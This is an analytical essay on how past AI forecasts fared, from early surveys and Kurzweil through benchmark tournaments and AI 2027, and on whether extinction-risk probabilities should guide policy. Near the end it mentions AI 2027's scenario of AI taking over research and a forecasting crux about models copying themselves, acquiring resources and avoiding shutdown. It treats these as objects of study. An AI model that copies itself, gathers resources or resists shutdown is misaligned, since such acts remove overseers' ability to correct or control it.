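The 17 people who chose twenty years or less had been proved wrong by 1992. The fifty years ran out in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Few people would say that a chatbot of 2022 had the intelligence of an adult, so the 20 people who chose fifty years were probably wrong too, and the largest group, who expected a longer wait, was probably right. But the choices were far apart, so someone who expected to wait 35 years had to pick twenty or fifty.

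Even so, the survey is good evidence against the idea that experts have said AI is twenty years away every year since Dartmouth. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that its median answer was fifty years, while almost all later surveys gave thirty to forty. She also noted that public statements, which are what people usually quote from the early years, tend to be more optimistic than surveys.

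Later surveys asked for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they asked, 170 answered. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. No such machine existed by 2022, so the first forecast earns a Brier score of 0.01. That score is excellent, but it is little evidence of forecasting skill, because someone who thought such a machine was impossible would have scored slightly better.

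Respondents at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop had been more doubtful. Müller and Bostrom report that 41 per cent thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would. The two surveys covered different questions. People who attend a conference on AI's history may also differ from those who answer an email about its future, and that difference could easily change the average answer.

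### Ninety-five forecasts and a mistaken column

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, commissioned a search for published predictions about AI. The search found 257 from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed these 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* and found that the forecasters contradicted one another.

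Armstrong, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reported in 2014 that the forecasts, excluding dates after 2100, had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging over time. More than a third of the forecasts put the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years away. The researchers found no evidence for the Maes-Garreau law, the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

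Forecasts of AI's arrival cluster at 15 to 25 years after they were made, which looks damning. A date about twenty years away is close enough to interest people, but few will remember to check it. If forecasters choose a distance that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date, someone who says "twenty years" today will say it again in ten years, and neither forecast is evidence of when AI will arrive.

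But the cluster doesn't prove that they did this. A person who has always expected AI in 2035 would have said "25 years" in 2010 and "20 years" in 2015. AI Impacts (2015) found that most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so similar distances are not surprising. The six earliest forecasts were unusually optimistic.

The 95 forecasts are also much less than 95 independent opinions. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a cleaned-up version of the collection and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups:

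- Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- Eighteen came from a close circle of futurists who had met in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists.
- Twenty-three came from people whom one interviewer, Alexander Kruel, questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Muehlhauser suspected that people from another social circle, such as machine learning researchers, would have collected rather different forecasts. AI Impacts compared the collection with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later.

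The analysis was mistaken in its most quotable result, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. It had a column for whether a forecast rested on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert opinion, and somebody had apparently read this as a list of experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups because they had given reasons for some forecasts but not others.

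Armstrong and Sotala agreed that Grace had found an error. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blamed a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because they had made the data public. The 2014 paper repeats the mistaken finding, so people still come across it. A similar but smaller error affects the 1972 survey. Müller and Bostrom print its results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62 and look like numbers of people.

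Armstrong then compared the forecasts again, using AI Impacts' division into four groups. "AGI researchers" are people working directly on artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
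| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, some with only a handful of people, but their forecasts seem to differ. People who had chosen to work on general intelligence expected it soonest, either because they knew more about it or because only optimists choose such work. We can't tell from the table which group was more accurate, because most of the dates are still in the future. The differences between the groups remove one reason for thinking that expertise makes no difference, but the absence of feedback is still a reason to doubt that it makes much.

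### Ray Kurzweil's record

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had worked on speech and text recognition, made unusually many dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He based the predictions on a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which is supposed to explain why evolution, technology and computing all speed up.

Armstrong and colleagues test this law by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. A few more meteor strikes could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have delayed the Industrial Revolution. If so, no general law fixed the timing of either. But it is hard to imagine a modern technological civilisation whose computers would not have improved exponentially. They conclude that the law is better read as a literary device, but that the narrower trend in computing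 is a respectable basis for a forecast.

To see how the predictions for 2009 had done, they broke them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers. Each volunteer received the numbers 1 to 172 in random order and worked down the list, and one finished it. They could count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Their 531 verdicts were:

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
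| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not decide | 11% |

Forty-two per cent of the verdicts were favourable, but some statements got more verdicts than others, so the share of predictions that came true may be slightly different. A less careful assessment, neither blind nor randomised, found 57 per cent false or weakly false.

Kurzweil's own figures were very different. He counted 102 of 108 predictions correct in one review and 127 of 147 in another, and added that even the wrong ones "were not all wrong". Armstrong and colleagues treat these figures as self-assessments, although he had commissioned investigations to produce them. The comparison is a good argument against ever letting forecasters score their own predictions. Kurzweil's scoring of himself resembles Simon's memory of his 1957 predictions.

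Whether 42 per cent is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were. Armstrong and colleagues call it impressive because many were quite specific. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would be harvesting unused computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. Armstrong and colleagues admit that hindsight makes difficulty hard to judge. Nobody in 1999 asked other informed people to guess about the same statements, so there is no baseline for Kurzweil's score.

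He also gave no probabilities. If we treat every statement as a certainty and leave out those judged "could not decide", his Brier score is about 0.52, roughly twice as bad as if he had given each one a 50 per cent chance. That is harsh on someone writing a popular book, not entering a contest, but it shows how much a forecaster's score worsens when they sound sure of everything.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. Armstrong organised 34 volunteers to assess 105 of them. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Kurzweil had expected telephone calls to include three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could mistake a caller for someone in the room. He had also expected a "fully convincing" artificial sense of touch to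 be widely available.

Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions concerned virtual reality, so they are partly one mistake counted several times. He could estimate from his trend roughly how much computing power people would have, but he had to guess what they would do with it. Computing did become cheap, yet most people did not want to spend their days in a headset.

Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast is still open. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The rules, which they wrote down beforehand, call for interviews of about two hours each, a much harder test than the five-minute conversations used in 2025.

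### Two surveys with the same questions

In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander checked the answers in about 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Of the milestones that could be judged, the median forecast was too early for six, too late for six, and exactly right for the history essay. Only one outcome fell outside the range the researchers had been 90 per cent sure of. They had been confident that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it hadn't.

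Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, asking mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of coming so soon. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had put four to ten years away.

Some of the nine milestones had already been reached when the researchers made their forecasts in 2022. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected that milestone in 2027. They did no better on the five milestones that ChatGPT later reached, which were still in the future. Respondents might have assumed that a question about something already done must mean something harder, but that wouldn't explain their errors on those five.

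Alexander's explanation is that people mostly forecast a number of years from the present rather than a particular date. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put human-level AI about thirty years away. On Alexander's account, the researchers put moderately hard tasks five to ten years off in both surveys. In 2016 that happened to be about right, but by 2022 the tasks were already done or only months away. Over the six years between surveys, however, the predicted date for the median milestone moved only three years later, half the shift expected if researchers had kept it the same number of years away.

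In the first survey, Grace asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every occupation, the median answer was 2138. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 77-year difference suggests that many researchers had no settled opinion to report.

Alexander's verdicts need updating. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, in 2051. In 2022 researchers expected it in 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, well above the best human score of 90. If that counts, the 2016 forecast was about 25 years too late and the 2022 forecast about two years too late. But the 2016 researchers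 also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and although robots now fold laundry, they don't yet do it that well.

### The MATH benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems, which makes resolution much easier than deciding whether an essay is good enough. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind about how well AI would do on several benchmarks a year later. One was MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school, university and professional subjects. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares the forecasts with what happened:

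| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would get above 20 per cent on MATH. Steinhardt had expected an even lower score, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected one lower still. The forecasters had some reason for their low estimates. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, stated that scores were rising very slowly as models got bigger and that real progress would probably need new methods. The forecasters assumed that this slow trend would continue, but it soon ended.

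The contest also covered recognising actions in videos and resisting images altered to fool a model. The forecasts for both were close, though progress on altered images was a little slower than expected. People mention the MATH forecast more often because it was so far off.

Steinhardt did much better when he tried again in mid-2022, after receiving quick, exact feedback on a similar question. A year later the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had given a 41 per cent chance to a result that low or lower. The MMLU result was at the 66th. Both are close to the middle, where a good forecaster's results should often fall.

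### The Metaculus tournament

Starting in 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for a forecasting tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The tournament had prizes and 111 questions about AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

Most of the questions asked for a quantity, such as a score or a number of papers, so Prieto used a log score, which depends on how much probability the forecasters gave to the value that came up. A forecast with its probability spread evenly over the range scores zero, and higher scores are better. The combined forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. They beat the even spread about 70 per cent of the time. Prieto concludes that the forecasts narrowly beat chance, despite the prizes.

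On average, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, though that might have been chance.

Prieto gives reasons to doubt that this shows AI doing better on tests than in the world. One of the computing questions was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT was released. The tournament is good evidence that people underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about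 anything else.

It also shows that forecasters were overconfident when they were too optimistic. In those cases, the true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of their forecast than between the 10th percentile and the median.

### The Olympiad question

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Some participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions about politics and economics, and others were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. Both groups also forecast nearer events, so the institute was able to score them in 2025.

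One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics competition for school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert 2030. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. The institute calculated that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and AI experts 8.6 per cent. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

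One such miss proves little, because events with a 2 per cent chance do happen. But the same people also underestimated how well AI would do on MATH, MMLU and a test of reading long passages. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and experts about 25 per cent. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so anyone who failed to expect it was bound to miss every one.

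Knowing about AI helped somewhat here, which counts against the mistaken finding about experts. Across all subjects, however, the institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much of some climate technologies, so they did not always bet against change.

Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups in the tournament also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending had reached the bottom of that range seven years early. A reader who looked up the tournament's records commented that the experts had started with higher figures and lowered them after discussion. The discussion seems to have made the experts more cautious when they should have been less so, although talking to other careful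 people usually improves a forecast.

### Forecasts for 2025

After so many underestimates, forecasters might have been expected to overshoot, and on benchmarks they mostly did neither. The survey that supplied the example of the Brier score collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's review compares the median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was under way:

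| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
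| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact. The least accurate was for Cybench, a test of hacking, where progress was much faster than forecasters expected. Some of them had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on such a test.

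Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. This puzzled Epoch AI, because their reasons had seemed sound, and it doubted that faulty questions were to blame. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen from those that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct answers. Those problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole set, so a system that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84 per cent. In that case, a forecast of 88 per cent was too high more because of the faulty tests than because the forecasters overestimated the systems.

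The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI calculates that the real one was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, their growth rates would have given at most $19 billion. The forecasters were hardly sceptics, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

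Epoch AI wrote the review with AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project, whose members have their own forecasts to defend. Most of the results are public numbers, though, so anyone can check them.

### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. In its early chapters, AI agents reach 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 65 per cent on OSWorld by the middle of 2025. According to Epoch AI's figures, the best agents were still below 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified at the end of the year, and they passed 65 per cent on OSWorld a few months late.

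The project graded its own predictions for 2025 early in 2026. It concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the speed in its scenario, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. That is a creditable result for a scenario many readers had dismissed as science fiction. Unlike Kurzweil in his self-assessments, the forecasters found that they had been too optimistic. Their conclusion about the qualitative predictions deserves less weight, because they had to judge whether events matched their own descriptions.

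In *AI 2027*, AI systems become better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the forecast speed, this would take about 35 months and happen around March 2028. But the calculation assumes that the rate stays at 65 per cent, and in the later chapters progress accelerates because AI does more of the research. A year in which AI did little of the research is weak evidence about whether that acceleration will happen.

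A Brier score can't be used for *AI 2027* because the scenario doesn't give a probability for each event. Its authors had also said that things could go more slowly, and some of them expected general AI later than 2027. People who say the scenario has failed because it is behind schedule, or succeeded because it is close, are treating it as a single forecast. Scoring the authors would require the probabilities they gave at the time.

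### Benchmarks, revenue and everyday life

Some people summarize such results by saying that AI improves quickly on tests and slowly in the world. This was roughly true of the forecasts Prieto studied and of Kurzweil's predictions about daily life. There is also good reason to expect it, because companies can train their models for a benchmark, and benchmark problems have clear answers and can be attempted without anyone's permission. A hospital or law firm that uses a system has to decide whether to trust it, and also has to change how people work and take the blame when something goes wrong.

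The results for 2025 don't fit the summary. Forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Revenue is a real-world effect, but it measures what customers will pay for the systems, which may be quite different from how much the systems help them. A company can buy access for its whole staff before it knows whether anyone works faster. Public concern also differed from the forecasts, growing much less than expected. "Real-world effects" therefore covers several different things, and we can infer little about the others from an error in one.

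Forecasts have been most clearly over-optimistic about robots. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry too early and to do well in the Putnam mathematics competition too late, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Brooks attached dates to more cautious predictions about robots, and so far they have been off by little, if at all.

So far, people's scores on near-term questions are of little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to do every job by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no clear link between people's accuracy on questions that had been resolved and how likely they thought AI was to destroy humanity. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree completely about what those scores will lead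 to.

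## How much weight an untested claim deserves

A forecast of human extinction by 2100 can't be proved wrong before then, and no one could confirm it if it came true. Some people want governments to act on such forecasts now, and others want governments to ignore them, but either decision would rest on untested claims.

### The case against using the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for ignoring the forecasts. They did not object to researchers making such estimates or companies using them, but they held that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids a company to release an AI model openly owes the company an explanation, and citing a forecaster's estimate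 of a 10 per cent risk is not enough.

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A probability can justify a costly restriction only if it comes from a record of similar events, a reliable theory, or a forecaster with proven skill at forecasts of that kind.
2. No past event is similar enough to an AI catastrophe.
3. Nobody has a reliable theory of how likely one is.
4. Nobody has proven skill at forecasting such events.
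5. So the probabilities of AI catastrophe cannot justify costly restrictions.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. People estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

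A good theory can make up for a missing record, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computing a human brain does and assume that a machine would need about as much to match it. Even if that assumption is right, we can't use it to predict whether people would lose control of the machine.

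That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Opinions also differed within each group. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said almost zero.

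Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters to show that track records cannot settle who is right. Both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the other forecaster would have the better Brier score.

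This exaggerates the difficulty, because the two forecasters judge different events and so have different luck. If both judged the same events, most of the luck would cancel out. About a hundred thousand forecasts would then be enough, or about a thousand if every event had a true chance below 1 per cent. But nobody has a thousand resolved forecasts about rare disasters, and skill at forecasting floods might not carry over to AI. Premise 4 therefore still holds, although the problem is much less hopeless than it would be if a trillion forecasts were needed.

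Track records can hide the opposite error too. The forecaster Nuño Sempere gives an example in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. If a pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting each year, someone who always says 2 per cent will have a worse record than someone who always says zero, until a pandemic comes. Even then, their Brier scores, where lower is better, barely differ. Over fifty years with one pandemic, the scores add up to 0.98 for the first forecaster and 1.00 for the second.

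Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates of extinction risk are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to guess too high. This last reason is weak here, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction. The others are good reasons to suspect the estimates, but they don't show how far to lower them.

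### Doing nothing also needs a reason

Narayanan and Kapoor called forecasts of extinction risk from AI unreliable, but they also wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander agreed that the forecasts were unreliable and asked how anyone could then be confident about the effects of restrictions. This is probably the best objection to the essay, because "likely to increase the risk" is also a forecast about AI catastrophe, and it has no better reference class, theory or track record than the forecasts they reject.

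Their essay leaves out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for who has to persuade whom in a democracy. But it isn't evidence that the danger is small, since a lack of support for an estimate of 10 per cent doesn't make 0.01 per cent any better supported.

Another reader's point supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A government needs to know how much a particular law would change the risk, and it can't learn that from a single probability of catastrophe. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, but it is hard to say what "nobody does anything" would mean for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable for customers who want products that follow instructions.

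The second reply is that governments cannot wait for proof. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence, "it may be too late". Molly Hickman, then working for the forecasting site Metaculus, answered them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that giving probabilities helps policymakers find the uncertainties that matter most and makes it possible to see who forecasts AI progress accurately. She is right about progress, where results come in every year, but forecasts of extinction can't be checked in this way. Numbers can also mislead. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have called her an optimist only if her estimate had been about a thousand times lower.

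How much the unreliability matters depends on how large a burden a measure would impose. Suppose a measure would halve the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent should accept a burden of up to 5 per cent of the harm the catastrophe would do, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent should accept only up to 0.05 per cent. Both will support a measure with a small burden, but only the first will support one with a large burden. So a government can take minor precautions without deciding whose estimate is right, but it can't avoid the question if it is considering a halt to AI development.

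Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander added that a government should check whether its policies would also be good if the risk is high. This is a useful correction, because a policy that does a little good whatever the risk may be far too weak if the danger is real.

They also warn against a version of Pascal's wager, in which extinction is so bad that even a minute chance of it justifies any sacrifice to prevent it. The warning is sound, but people who put the chance at 10 per cent don't need that argument. If they are mistaken, the mistake is in their estimate.

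People who disagree about the risk can still agree on many policies. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. They all wanted AI developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate systems during training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, but their shared recommendations do not include restricting AI development.

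### Trusting people who have been right before

The third reply is that some of the people now warning about AI deserve a hearing because they have been right before. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and wrote an article about his dismay at how much of the talk was about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says he was wrong and the people talking about AI were right to expect it to improve quickly and matter enormously. He had assumed a real danger would already have alarmed mainstream institutions, and he had distrusted any argument that needed many leaps of imagination.

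He also cites more recent successes. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who come from the same community, forecast the AI developments of 2025 very accurately, though they expected too little revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews now works for the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded research on AI risk, so he is not a neutral judge, though describing his own mistake counts in his favour.

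People remember successes better than failures. Matthews, for example, says he doesn't remember everyone he met in 2015. The three he names became a co-founder of Anthropic, the person responsible for its model Claude's personality, and the founder of Redwood Research. Two of them were not yet working on AI safety full-time, so they illustrate successful careers more than successful forecasts.

Matthews also defines the group he trusts as those who were predicting transformative AI more than ten years ago. Choosing people because a prediction of theirs came true guarantees that they were right about it. If a thousand people each call ten coin tosses, about one will probably get all ten right, but that person's eleventh call will be no better than anyone else's. Forecasting AI takes more skill than calling coin tosses, but a fair test would still include everyone who made such claims and all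 the claims they made.

That longer list would include some failures:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worried about AI for longer than almost anyone, failed to foresee the rise of language models, as Sempere points out.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, has accepted that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in a scenario he wrote in 2021.
- The Extropians, a circle of futurists in the 1990s, are Matthews's own example of this kind of speculation going badly wrong. Nick Bostrom was active on their mailing list, so it would be too convenient to treat them as a separate group.

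The group's members also contradict one another about 2027, so some of them will be able to say they expected whatever happens. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early that year, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6 per cent chance. It also says it would have been better if the company had made predictions about the steps along the way.

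The forecasts for 2025 are better evidence because they were made before the year began. But Matthews chose which two forecasters to mention. The survey for 2025 scored everyone who took part, and those who expected human-level AI soonest did about as well as the rest.

Matthews's experience is still a good argument against ignoring a warning about AI because hardly anybody believes it or because it sounds like science fiction. Those reasons for ignoring AI misled him in 2015. But the people he met were right that AI would become important, which is a different claim from saying that it will kill everyone.

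### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser observed in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that believers in long-range forecasting list old forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list embarrassing ones. He looked for systematic studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a new one, but found it hard to learn much from any of them.

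Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a program that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. The researchers who tried to score it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 or over.

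Like Kurzweil's predictions, most of these forecasts came without probabilities, and the old studies seldom compare them with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, on the same questions. The number of forecasts that came true is therefore weak evidence of skill.

Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies went back to check the results. Few of the studies were controlled experiments, so they can't show which methods produced better forecasts.

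The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his studies of political experts, but few of his ten-year questions had come due when he published his main results in 2005. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller decline than he had expected. According to Sempere, a 2023 paper reports a Brier score of 0.07 (0 is perfect) for experts' 25-year forecasts about things that change slowly. Someone who always predicted no change might also do well on such questions, so the experts' score needs to be compared with the score for that strategy.

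The record of early AI predictions is therefore poor evidence for either side. Someone who cites failed forecasts from the 1960s to show that nobody can foresee an AI catastrophe relies on the same unreliable record as someone who cites the successes.

### When nearer evidence bears on a distant claim

Events in the next few years can be evidence about 2100, but only under a condition that Bayes' rule makes exact. Call the distant claim H and the nearer observation E. The rule is

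P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

where P(H) is the probability of the claim before the observation and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is how likely the observation is if the claim is true, and P(E | not H) is how likely it is if the claim is false.

Suppose someone thinks the claim is 20 per cent likely. She expects a particular observation with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. If she makes the observation, her probability for the claim rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 per cent. If she looks and doesn't find what she expected, it falls to about 3 per cent.

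If the observation instead has probability 0.9 whether the claim is true or false, the calculation becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72), which is 20 per cent, the same as where she started. She has learned nothing about the claim, even though she predicted the event correctly.

The same reasoning limits how much the successes Matthews describes can show. People who fear an AI catastrophe expected rapid progress, but so did many people who think AI will be wonderful. Rapid progress makes catastrophe more likely than if AI had stalled, because a weak machine couldn't cause one, but it does very little to show which group is right.

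### Sceptics and worriers in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for observations that would separate two such groups. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI spent eight weeks arguing in the spring of 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their remaining disagreement.

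The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". These are much the abilities that a system with Omohundro's drives would need to act on them. The median answers to this question and one about economic growth were:

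| | Worriers | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | About 23% | 0.1% |
| Chance that US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 25% | 0.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 25% | 0.1% |

The question about growth works like the second example of Bayes' rule. The groups disagreed about growth and will find out who was closer, but neither thought the answer had any bearing on catastrophe. This is easy to overlook when one side of an argument about AI gets an economic forecast right and claims to be right about the rest of the argument too.

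The question about dangerous abilities is better evidence, at least for the sceptics. Going from 0.1 to 1 per cent means they thought the finding was about ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't. For the worriers, the ratio was only about 1.1. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The worriers already found the theory convincing, so a demonstration would add little for them.

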